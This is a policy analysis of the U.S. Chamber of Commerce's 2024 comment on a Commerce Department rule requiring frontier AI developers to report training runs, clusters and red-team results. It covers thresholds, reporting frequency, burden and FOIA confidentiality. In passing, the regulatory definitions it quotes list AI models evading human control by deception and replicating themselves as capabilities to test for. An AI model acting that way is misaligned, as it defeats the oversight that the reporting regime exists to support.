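# The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's objections to the 2024 proposed rule on frontier AI reporting

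## What the rule would have required and what the Chamber wrote

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, proposed requiring companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models or assemble the largest computing clusters to report to it every quarter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a private federation of businesses, responded with a two-page letter on October 11, 2024. The Chamber wanted annual reports, clearer instructions on how to prepare them, and an assurance that outsiders could not obtain them, but it did not oppose reporting as such. BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

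### The statute, the order and the first survey

BIS is best known for export controls, but it also surveys American industries for the armed services and other agencies. The surveys usually cover employment, supply chains, finances and research spending. The proposed rule, which BIS published in the Federal Register (2024), would have added a section on AI to the regulations that govern those surveys.

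The legal basis for the surveys is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the President direct and survey private industry for the national defense. Section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555) lets the government demand information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and restricts what it may disclose. Earlier presidential and departmental delegations had given BIS the power to demand information.

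Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring two kinds of reports under the Defense Production Act. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to disclose its existence, location and total computing power. Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to develop one, had to supply information "on an ongoing basis" about their training plans, security and safety tests.

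The order and the proposed rule both define a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

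On January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. A note published the same day by the law firm Akin, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had announced at a Hoover Institution event that the government would use the DPA. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) confirmed that the administration had used the act to compel developers to report.

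The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reports that by October 30, 2024, companies had told Commerce about their plans to train powerful models, their large clusters and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The Chamber was therefore writing about a kind of reporting that had already been tried. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the proposed rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), called the January exercise a "pilot survey". The rule would have made it an ongoing requirement. Companies that had already answered in full would have had to report only additions and changes.

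BIS gave several reasons for wanting ongoing reports. It expected makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software to build these models into their products, and it wanted to know how many American companies could supply the models. It also wanted to judge whether the models were reliable enough for uses where an accident could kill someone, and whether they could withstand a cyberattack. Finally, foreign adversaries or non-state groups might use such models to develop weapons, so the government wanted to hear early about any dangerous capability a developer found.

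### What would trigger a report

The duty to report would depend on "applicable activities", under way or planned within six months. The regulatory text in the Federal Register defines two of them. One is a training run that uses more than 10^26 computational operations, the single additions and multiplications by which a model learns from data. The other is acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster that meets both of these conditions:

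- its machines connect to one another, directly or through other machines, over data center networking of more than 300 gigabits per second;
- its theoretical peak is above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, not counting the speed-up that some chips gain by skipping zeros ("without sparsity").

Under a note to the text, a multiply-accumulate step, D = A × B + C, counts as two operations. These steps make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network.

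A cluster exactly at the threshold, running continuously at its theoretical peak, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of the peak and would take longer.

Whether a model must be reported depends only on the computing power used to train it. BIS described dual-use foundation models as its target, but the regulatory text covers "any AI model training run" above the computing threshold, so a sufficiently large weather forecasting model would presumably require a notification. "Training" includes fine-tuning as well as pre-training. The order had set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but BIS left those models to a separate survey.

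BIS changed the order's criteria for clusters. It raised the networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, as the law firm Mayer Brown pointed out in *US Department Of Commerce Issues Proposal To Require Reporting* (2024). It also dropped the condition that the machines sit together in a single data center. The higher speed narrows the range of clusters covered, but dropping the single-site condition could widen it. Other commenters disputed where the thresholds should be.

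The proposed rule defines "covered U.S. persons" broadly, to include citizens, permanent residents, any individual located in the United States, and any organization formed under American law, along with its foreign branches. Universities and nonprofit research centers are not exempt. In practice, the thresholds would exclude nearly all of them. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time of publication, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and wrote that the minimum threshold in the order was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that the new survey would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. BIS expected the number of companies to grow as the technology advanced, but said later updates to the thresholds might limit that growth.

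### From the first email to the last affirmation

The procedure would start with an emailed notification, due on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. Each notification would have to identify the applicable activities planned for the six months after its due date.

Because the window is six months long and filings are due every three months, the windows overlap. A developer that decided in March to begin a qualifying training run in September would include the run in its April notification and again in July. It would probably include the run in October as well, since BIS said in the preamble (the commentary that precedes the regulatory text) that reports would also cover activities that had occurred during the quarter.

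After a company submitted a notification, BIS would send it questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer all of them. If BIS found a notification or an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days from BIS's notice to submit a corrected version, and BIS could keep requesting corrections until it was satisfied. The company would have seven days to answer questions clarifying an earlier answer, though here it could ask for an extension. The text sets no deadline for BIS to send its initial questions, so a company could not know in advance when its 30 days would begin.

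The questions themselves do not appear in the proposed rule. BIS would prescribe the form of the answers in instructions sent after a notification, and it listed only the topics that the questions must address:

- current and planned work on training, developing or producing dual-use foundation models, including the physical and cyber protections around the training process;
- who owns and possesses the model weights (the trained parameters, which are enough to run the model), and how the company guards them;
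- the results of red-team tests, with any measures taken in response;
- other information on the safety and reliability of the models, or on activities or risks that raise national security concerns.

BIS gave more detail about the tests in the preamble. It wanted results on whether a model makes it easier for non-state groups to obtain biological weapons, finds and exploits software vulnerabilities, can influence real or virtual events, or could replicate itself. The list of topics is open-ended, since the questions "may not be limited to" it. None of the topics mentions a cluster's location or total computing power, even though the order had told Commerce to collect both.

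A company whose activity had ended would have to email BIS for each of the next seven quarters to affirm that it had no applicable activities. It could then stop until it had something new to report. In the preamble, BIS describes the seven filings slightly differently, as affirmations that nothing has changed since the last report, and says that a company with no changes can make "a simple notification to that effect". The regulatory text does not give that option to a company that still has applicable activities.

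The penalties for failing to comply could be serious for individuals, though not for companies of this size. Mayer Brown noted that the existing survey regulations, which would apply to the new section, allow a fine of up to $10,000 or imprisonment for up to a year.

### The Chamber's letter

The Chamber wrote to Secretary Raimondo about the proposed rule on the last day for comments (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024). Michael Richards, a senior director at the Chamber Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC), signed the letter. C_TEC is the Chamber's technology policy arm. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Our Mission* page, it represents technology companies "large and small, mature and startups", as well as other businesses that use technology, and runs a working group on AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also posted the letter online with the same wording under a title that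 begins "CTEC Comments", so the Chamber's comment and the C_TEC comment are one document, in which C_TEC speaks for the Chamber.

The Chamber mainly asked for annual reports. It argued that the proposal did not "meet an appropriate level of justification for quarterly reporting", and based its case on workload. It divided BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours among 15 companies, which gives about 333 hours each for a year's four reports. It wrote that a survey of its members suggested the true burden was higher, but did not give its own estimate of the hours. It said a single report would require work from the staff who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, and evaluate and red-team them, as well as the business teams that forecast customers' demand for computing and the lawyers who support all of these groups.

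The Chamber also asked for clearer instructions, because the proposal "lacks the specificity that companies need". Its one example was whether a company must keep reporting a cluster that it has already reported in an earlier quarter. The question is fair. Read literally, the reporting requirement is triggered when a company acquires, develops or comes into possession of a cluster, which would suggest that the company reports it once. But the order also covered anyone who merely "possesses" a cluster, and BIS wrote in the preamble of companies that continue to file for as long as they meet the requirements. The answer might have mattered less if BIS had carried the "simple notification" over into the regulatory text.

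The Chamber also encouraged BIS to meet with the companies and organizations likely to fall within the rule, once BIS had supplied the missing detail, to figure out how reporting would work in practice. Finally, the Chamber asked BIS to keep the reports confidential and secure because they would contain "highly sensitive information", and to exempt them from requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone access to federal records unless an exemption applies. BIS had already said in the preamble that it would treat the information as confidential under section 705. The Chamber did not mention that commitment or explain why it might not be enough.

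BIS invited comment on every part of the proposal but expressed particular interest in the quarterly schedule, the collection and storage of the data, and the thresholds. The Chamber gave a direct answer on how often companies should report. But BIS had also asked about "alternatives for achieving timely reporting", and the Chamber did not explain how the government would learn in good time of a training run that began just after an annual filing. The Chamber asked BIS to store the data securely but proposed no method for doing so, such as a way to transmit the files or a limit on how long BIS should hold them.

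The Chamber wrote nothing about the threshold of 10^26 operations, the new networking speed or the removal of the single-site condition, although these determine which of its members would have to report.

The Chamber also did not dispute that the DPA gives BIS the authority to demand the reports. Four days earlier, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market advocacy group, had challenged that authority, calling for BIS to withdraw the rule as an abuse of the act. The Chamber asked for changes to the reporting system and offered to work with the department on them.

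## Who would report, how often and at what cost

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for annual reports, arguing that BIS had underestimated the work and that every report would need contributions from many specialist teams. Both claims may be true, but how often companies should report also depends on what the government would lose by hearing from them less often, which the Chamber did not discuss.

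### The hours

The Chamber divided BIS's figure of 5,000 hours a year by 15 companies and called the result "a maximum of 333 hours" for each company. But 333 hours, or about 83 a quarter, is the average if all 15 companies report. Fifteen was the top of BIS's range, and the average would be higher if fewer companies reported: 500 hours for ten, or 1,000 for five. So 333 is the lowest average consistent with BIS's figures, and BIS may have expected companies to spend far more time than the Chamber assumed.

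BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours is hard to assess because the agency did not explain in the Federal Register how it reached that figure or how many companies it had in mind. The term "new respondents" might also leave out companies that had already answered the January 2024 survey.

Two other trade associations did the same division. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* correctly describes 333 hours as an average, but treats 15 as BIS's estimate of the number of companies when it was the upper limit. CCIA thought the real burden would be far greater. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) also expected a higher number, based on its members' experience. Neither said how much higher. The Chamber's survey of its members was no more precise, and its letter did not say how many had answered, so a reader cannot tell whether the true figure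 is nearer 400 hours or 4,000. Companies that had answered the January survey could presumably have counted the hours they spent on it, and those counts would have been much better evidence.

Even a large error in BIS's estimate might not matter much to companies of this size. If the true burden were ten times the estimate, each of 15 companies would spend about 3,300 hours a year, less than two full-time employees work. *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the rule, describes compliance costs as minimal compared with the cost of developing large models or running computing clusters.

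The Chamber's second premise is stronger. The teams it listed correspond closely to the topics BIS meant to ask about, and the people who build and red-team frontier models are hard to replace for a week. But the list does not show how much time an annual schedule would save. Some work, such as coordination and legal review, recurs with every report. A company must do other work, such as compiling the year's test results, however often it reports. If each report needs F hours of recurring work and the year's content needs V hours in total, then n reports take nF + V hours. Under BIS's average, 4F + V = 333. If all of the work recurs, moving to one report a year saves about 250 hours. If only half of it does, the saving is about 125 hours.

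CCIA also asked BIS to give companies 60 days to answer its questions, twice the 30 days in the proposed rule. The longer deadline would relieve the same specialists without making the reports less frequent. CCIA and SIIA worried about BIS's workload too, and SIIA thought the data might be less useful because there would be so much of it. With 15 companies, BIS would receive at most 60 quarterly sets of answers a year, although the open-ended questions could make each set long.

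The Chamber had a stronger case when it complained that BIS had not justified a quarterly schedule. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* points out that under the existing survey regulations, a company had to report only when BIS issued a survey. BIS defended the change in a single sentence, which said that quarterly notices would give the government timely information and that a regular schedule would help companies plan. It did not explain why reports every six months would be too slow.

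### What an annual report would miss

If companies filed once a year, on January 15, and the rule kept its six-month look-ahead, each filing would cover plans only up to July 15. BIS would not learn of activities planned for the other half of the year until after they had begun. For example, a training run that began in August and ended in September would not be reported until the following January, however long the company had been planning it.

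A developer could complete a large training run within a six-month gap. At 40% of its theoretical peak, the smallest cluster that the rule covers could complete 10^26 operations in 29 days. Newer facilities are much faster. The research institute Epoch AI puts the largest known data center at the equivalent of roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so at 40% of its peak that data center would need about four days. Developers usually train their leading models for longer than these minimums. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, which is still well under six months.

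The table shows how much lead time would guarantee, under each reporting schedule, that BIS heard of a training run before it began. Lead time is the interval between a company's decision to train a model and the start of the run.

| Schedule | Look-ahead | Lead time that guarantees advance notice |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly (the proposed rule) | 6 months | 3 months |
| Twice a year (an option for CCIA and SIIA) | 6 months | 6 months |
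| Annual (the Chamber) | 6 months | None, for runs that begin more than 6 months after a filing |
| Annual | 12 months | 12 months |

CCIA and SIIA said they would accept reports twice a year or annually, so the Chamber asked for more than its allies needed. Twice-yearly reporting also comes close to what some supporters of the rule could tolerate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, considered the quarterly schedule generally appropriate and anything less frequent than every six months insufficient. It suggested tying the interval to the typical length of large training runs, so that reports would become more frequent if runs became shorter. The Center for AI Policy supported quarterly reports. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, supported the proposal in its *Response to proposed rule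 by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) and did not object to the reporting frequency.

Companies could report annually, as the Chamber wanted, if each report covered the activities they planned for the next 12 months, but BIS would still get only part of what it wanted. MIRI observed that progress was so rapid that developers struggled to predict their own activities even six months ahead. Covering a longer period also wouldn't get test results to BIS sooner, because a company cannot report results before it has them. If red-teamers found in February that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, BIS might not learn of it for 11 months under annual reporting.

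Notices tied to events would work better. MIRI proposed that a company that unexpectedly decides on a training run above the threshold should tell BIS promptly, for example within one business week. This would remove the temptation to start a risky run just after filing a report. The Future of Life Institute's *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) proposed a one-week deadline for reporting capabilities that a developer had not foreseen. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommended letting BIS request extra reports when a sudden breakthrough falls between the quarterly dates.

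All three meant these notices to supplement quarterly reports, and Chaudhry also wanted the quarterly reports to cover more. But the same notices could make annual reports tolerable. A company whose plans did not change would report once a year, while BIS would still hear of a new training run or a dangerous test result within days.

Under such a system, someone at each company would have to watch for reportable events all year, and BIS would have to define when a loose plan becomes a decision. BIS would also have to keep its follow-up questions short. Most of the work is in answering them rather than in sending the first email, so companies would gain little if every event brought a full questionnaire. Alternatively, BIS could have kept the quarterly emails and sent the full questionnaire only once a year, a compromise the Chamber did not consider.

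Two states have since put event-based deadlines into law. California requires developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they involve death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. New York allows 72 hours, according to a comparison of state and international laws in *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Lawmakers evidently consider short deadlines workable, although an incident report arrives much later than notice of a planned training run.

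### Reporting the same cluster twice

The reporting burden depends considerably on the answer to the Chamber's question about clusters that a company has already reported. If a company took possession of a large cluster and ran it unchanged for five years, a literal reading of the regulatory text would require one notification and then seven quarterly affirmations that the company had no applicable activities, even though the cluster was running. After that, the company would send BIS nothing more about the cluster unless it planned a training run above the threshold or another qualifying cluster. If continued possession is enough to require a report, as the preamble suggests, the company would file about 20 times in five years instead of eight.

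The content of each filing matters more than the number of filings. The regulatory text omits the preamble's concessions to companies with little or nothing new to report. If continued possession of machines counted as an applicable activity under that text, a company could face a questionnaire about them every quarter, even if nothing had changed. BIS almost certainly did not intend this, but only the regulatory text would have become part of the Code of Federal Regulations, and a cautious lawyer would advise a client to follow it.

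The Chamber was right to ask for clarification. SIIA asked the same question about both models and clusters in continuous use, and CCIA sensibly proposed that, after the first report, a company with no new developments would only affirm that the model or cluster was still operating. BIS could have added that in a sentence, and it could also have explained whether adding chips to an existing cluster counts as "developing" one, since companies often build clusters in stages. The Chamber's example gives weaker support to its argument about hours, because BIS had already said in the preamble that it meant to spare companies from repeating themselves.

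### Whether to count operations

The Chamber did not challenge the thresholds, but other commenters disagreed about whether computing power ("compute") should trigger a report at all. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, from a technology think tank, call compute a poor measure of risk because some models trained with enormous compute may be harmless, while a more efficient model may perform better and be more dangerous. The center wanted BIS to base its thresholds on performance and revise them as capabilities changed. It cited draft guidelines for assessing risk by evaluating what a model can do, written by the AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department.

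A rule that requires six months' notice needs a trigger that developers can estimate in advance, such as the number of operations a training run will take. Nobody can measure the performance of a model that does not yet exist. SIIA, which did not oppose a compute threshold, warned that the performance benchmarks then in favor were imperfect proxies, that developers might game them, and that they would probably change. MIRI called compute an imperfect proxy too, but the best measure available. The Center for AI Policy supported compute as an interim threshold that BIS should keep revising.

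A compute threshold can capture harmless models and miss dangerous ones. When it captures a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork, and BIS can recognize from the answers that the model is harmless. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because BIS never sends its developer any questions. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI after training, accepts compute thresholds as "a useful pre-screen" but notes that they ignore the computing power a model uses when it runs. It lists several ways to reach frontier capabilities below a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and letting a model compute for longer on each answer.

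More efficient training has the same effect. MIRI cited an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model two years later with about an eighth of the operations, well under the threshold.

Evidence from later models supports some of these worries. Transformer reported in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in pretraining than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had estimated GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, already below the proposed threshold. Transformer also reported that xAI's Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, although xAI had pretrained it on more data than any earlier model. Compute still correlates with capability over several orders of magnitude, but it does not reliably predict which of two leading models is stronger.

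GPT-5 also exposes a gap in the proposed rule, which counts fine-tuning as training but does not specify whether a developer should add the operations used in fine-tuning to those used in pretraining. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations in pretraining and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold only if BIS treated the two stages as one run. CCIA complained that the definition of a training run was unclear. It and SIIA also asked BIS to adopt a consistent method of counting, based on principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. Under California's later law, developers add all the stages together, as the California Department of Technology explains.

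METR told BIS in October 2024 that it expected the rule to affect few organizations, "if any, at present". Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released four months later, as the first model known to exceed the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations, and estimates that its training used 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch's list from mid-2025 contains 33 models above 10^25 operations, but only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch labels the estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

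Epoch projected in May 2025 that about 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 were 10 and 80. It is hard to count the models firmly for 2026 because developers often do not publish enough information for outsiders to estimate their compute. The projection also leaves out models that companies train but never announce, which the rule would have covered.

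The number of models could grow without many more companies having to report, because one developer may train several large models. A projection of 30 models is compatible with BIS's upper limit of 15 companies. But the burden on each company would grow, and a fixed threshold would eventually cover smaller companies. SIIA was already worried about start-ups in 2024, when the threshold excluded practically all of them. New York has since added a second test, annual revenue above $500 million, and Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* estimates that the state's law applies to only a handful of companies.

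The Center for Data Innovation also feared that the rule would burden open-source projects, which may have no clear owner to answer questions about model weights. That concern seems limited at this scale, because the duty to notify would fall on whoever conducted the training run, and an informal group of volunteers does not have a cluster capable of 10^26 operations. Contributors who later adapt the model with little compute would stay below the threshold.

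BIS could have revised the thresholds, as Executive Order 14110 directed, but it would have faced pressure both to raise and to lower them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, which is a reason to raise a fixed threshold to keep the number of reports manageable. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, since each year developers can train an equally capable model with less compute. The same paper points out that compute thresholds depend on figures that developers report themselves. Chaudhry proposed a federal registry of large collections of advanced chips, which BIS could use to check those figures.

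California kept the threshold at 10^26 operations but requires its Department of Technology to review the definition every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training begins that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Developers can generally predict whether they will cross a compute threshold, but outsiders would have difficulty verifying this without something like Chaudhry's registry.

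## Whether the reports would stay secret

Finally, the Chamber asked BIS to make the reports confidential, store them securely and exempt them from FOIA requests. These are separate protections. Confidential status limits what officials may do with a report, secure storage keeps out intruders, and a FOIA exemption lets BIS refuse a member of the public who asks for a copy. BIS had already promised confidential status when the Chamber wrote. It had no power to create a FOIA exemption, although existing ones would probably cover most of what companies sent. The industry had the best reason to worry about security, because BIS had proposed almost nothing on it.

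### What a leak could reveal

A competitor might learn the most from the quarterly notification, the shortest document. It would show that a company planned a very large training run, and the competitor could use that information to time its own releases.

A foreign intelligence service would probably care more about how a company guards its model weights. A description of the defenses would help it plan a theft, and stolen weights would save it the cost of training a model. Red-team results could also help malicious users. Someone who read that a model helps with some step in making a pathogen would know which model to try and what to ask it. The risk would be greater if the developer had not yet fixed the problem.

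The location of a large cluster is harder to keep secret, since the data center is visible from the air. The location becomes more sensitive when a document also describes what the company is training there and how it protects the site. BIS had left locations off its list of topics, but MIRI's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) recommended asking for them, along with each cluster's usage, security and emergency response protocols.

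BIS would also hold the companies' reports in one place, so a spy who now has to break into several companies could find descriptions of their defenses at one agency. BIS acknowledged in the Federal Register that the information was "extremely sensitive".

### The promise of confidentiality

Section 705(d) of the DPA protects information if the President deems it confidential or the company supplying it asks for confidential treatment. Nobody may publish or disclose it unless the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Willful violations carry a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

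BIS implemented the statute through 15 CFR 702.3, one of the survey regulations it issued in 2015. Under that section, BIS deems every survey response confidential, so a company does not have to request confidentiality, though it may. BIS said in the Federal Register (2015) that such a request would probably be redundant.

The Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, now holds the President's power to release information. The official in charge of collecting the reports would therefore decide whether to publish them, and neither the statute nor the regulation requires BIS to warn the company first. But the test favors secrecy, because the Under Secretary would have to find that withholding the information would harm the national defense. That might be true if red-teamers found a dangerous flaw that other developers' models shared and BIS needed to alert those developers.

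In the preamble to the proposed rule, BIS extended both protections to "all information submitted to the Department under this rule". But it did not repeat that promise in the proposed section 702.7 of the regulations, and the existing section 702.3 covers only information submitted "in response to a survey". A company's answers to BIS's questions would probably qualify, since the regulations define a survey as a questionnaire "or other request for information". The quarterly notification fits that definition less well, because a company would send it before BIS had asked it any questions.

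A company could deal with this by requesting confidential treatment in its notification, which would then fall directly under section 705(d). BIS could have solved the problem for everyone by adding a sentence to section 702.7, and the Chamber would have had a good, small point if it had asked for one.

### Whether FOIA would reach the reports

FOIA's Exemption 3 covers records that another federal statute protects from disclosure. The *Department of Justice Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* says that the protection must generally come from the statute itself, and that an agency's own interpretation cannot turn a law into an Exemption 3 statute. BIS therefore could not have exempted the reports just by writing an exemption into the rule.

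The other trade associations worded the request more carefully. CCIA wanted the rule to "explicitly state" that the reports would be exempt, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether they would be. The Chamber's request makes the most sense if the Chamber, too, was asking BIS to confirm an existing exemption.

Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act might not qualify as a withholding statute under Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act. A statute qualifies if it leaves officials no discretion to release the records, sets "particular criteria for withholding", or refers to "particular types of matters". Statutes enacted after October 2009 must also cite the exemption, but that requirement doesn't apply to section 705(d), which dates from 1950.

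Commerce treats section 705(d) as an Exemption 3 statute. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Used by Federal Departments and Agencies in Conjunction with Exemption 3* shows that Commerce cited it four times in fiscal year 2025. That list puts an asterisk beside each statute that a federal court has accepted, and section 705(d) has no asterisk. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) includes a different secrecy provision of the DPA, for reviews of foreign investment, but not section 705(d). The list also leaves out statutes that no court has considered, so section 705(d) has not necessarily lost in court. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Exemption 3 Statutes*, an undated and apparently old list, also omits section 705(d).

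The closest precedent is unfavorable. Judge Robinson (1978), in *American Jewish Congress et al., Appellants, v. Juanita M. Kreps*, wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., about a secrecy clause in the Export Administration Act of 1969. Like section 705(d), the clause protected information that officials deemed confidential or that the supplier asked them to keep confidential. Agency heads could release it if they found that withholding it was contrary to "the national interest". The court held that the clause did not qualify under Exemption 3. Its ruling concerned only the export law, but its reasoning carries over to section 705(d) fairly easily:

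| Way to qualify | The 1969 export law | Section 705(d), on the same reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No discretion to release | Failed: agency heads could release information | Would probably fail: the President or a delegate can release it |
| Particular types of matters | Failed: it covered anything obtained under the act | Would probably fail: it covers anything obtained under section 705 |
| Particular criteria | Failed: "national interest" was too vague | Uncertain: "national defense" is narrower |

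BIS's best argument would rest on the words "national defense". Robinson contrasted the export law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which allows officials to publish certain information only if they can do so "without undue risk to the common defense and security". That standard was specific enough because Congress had identified the harm that publication might cause.

Section 705(d) covers a similar subject to the Atomic Energy Act, but an official applying it asks whether secrecy would be dangerous, rather than whether publication would be, and it does not identify any harm from publication. The DPA also defines national defense broadly enough to include energy production, space and homeland security. A court could reasonably decide the question either way, though the 1978 reasoning leans against BIS.

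Congress could settle whether the reports would stay secret by naming the kind of record it wants to protect. A later export-control provision, which covers information about license applications, is on the U.S. Department of Justice's list of statutes that courts have accepted as grounds for withholding records.

Section 705 is also one of the parts of the DPA that expire unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the act's authorities lapsed from October to November 2025. A lapse would not necessarily expose old reports. In a 2003 case described in the U.S. Department of Justice's guide, the same appeals court let Commerce withhold export-license records even though the export law had lapsed when the request arrived. But an executive order had kept that law's secrecy provision in effect, and Congress later renewed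 it.

Even if section 705(d) did not protect the reports, BIS could turn to Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person. In many cases, courts used to require agencies to show that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for data on individual stores' food stamp payments. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether such an assurance is always necessary.

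The Agriculture Department had first tried to withhold the same data under Exemption 3. It lost on appeal in 2014 because the secrecy statute it relied on did not cover the data, but Exemption 4 protected the data anyway. BIS could be in a similar position. Developers normally keep their training plans and security details private, and BIS had promised confidentiality. Exemption 4 would not cover red-team results that a company had already published, but releasing those again would do no harm. A requester might argue that a test for dangerous capabilities is not "commercial" information. BIS could respond that the results bear directly on whether a company can sell the model.

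The Chamber's request has some practical value. An assurance in the regulation that the reports will stay private would strengthen a later claim under FOIA Exemption 4, although it would not itself be an exemption. It would help most with the quarterly notifications, which section 702.3 may not cover.

### Email, storage and access

Companies would have had to email their notifications to an ordinary address at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but the proposed rule did not require email for the more sensitive answers to BIS's questions. BIS already had an alternative, since other surveys are generally "presented on an electronic survey system", according to its page about them. It did not say whether it would use that system for the AI reports. BIS gave more detailed instructions for protecting confidential comments on the rule, including the letters that should begin each file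 name, than for protecting the reports.

At a House hearing on March 21, 2024, six months before BIS published the proposal, Representative Nancy Mace objected that the executive order would force developers to hand over proprietary data (Washington Times, 2024). Mace, a South Carolina Republican who chaired the Oversight Committee's cyber panel, was particularly concerned about giving the data to Commerce because hackers had compromised department employees' emails the year before. The breach is a strong argument against sending training plans to a government inbox, though it does not show that BIS's survey system was unsafe.

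SIIA warned against emailing reports as encrypted attachments and sending the password in a separate email, since an intruder who can read the inbox would find both. It suggested a submission portal like the one the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency uses to collect software makers' statements about their security practices. However the reports arrived, SIIA wanted BIS to keep them in an isolated environment, control who could open them and restrict copying from it. CCIA also wanted something safer than email and asked BIS to describe its security protocols in the rule. A general description would be reasonable, but publishing the details could help an attacker.

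The Chamber offered nothing so specific. The label "confidential" would not by itself have triggered the clearances and protected networks that the government uses for classified files, because BIS's regulations distinguish that label from the classification of national security information.

CCIA and SIIA also asked BIS to collect less. SIIA wanted companies to hand over only records narrowly tailored to the national defense concerns in the proposal. Collecting less is the most reliable protection, because records that BIS doesn't hold can't be stolen from it. But this conflicts with what MIRI wanted, which was more detail about clusters and safety practices. MIRI proposed a tiered system of confidentiality to balance security against the need to share information. BIS might, for example, circulate the number of planned training runs fairly widely but let only a few cleared officials read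 how a company protects its weights.

Section 705 also lets the government inspect records on a company's premises, so BIS officials could have read the most sensitive documents, such as detailed security plans, on site and left with only their conclusions. This would have taken more staff time, but it seems manageable with at most 15 companies.

Sharing with other agencies is harder to assess, because the statute does not specify whether giving a report to another department counts as disclosing it. The U.S. Code's notes show that in 1953 Congress added a paragraph about information collected by the Office of Price Stabilization, a Korean War agency, and barred its disclosure "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress repealed that paragraph in 1992. The surviving text has no such language about other agencies, which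 suggests that section 705(d) allows sharing within the government, but this is not conclusive because the repealed paragraph covered only one agency's records.

The Chamber did not say whether "confidential" should mean confidential within BIS. Keeping reports within BIS would reduce the number of people who could leak them, but it would defeat much of the rule's purpose. Other agencies use BIS's surveys, and BIS would presumably need outside specialists to judge whether a red-team result about biological weapons was alarming. A written list of which agencies could see each kind of information, and what security they must provide, would have answered the companies' concern without keeping the reports from the people who needed them.

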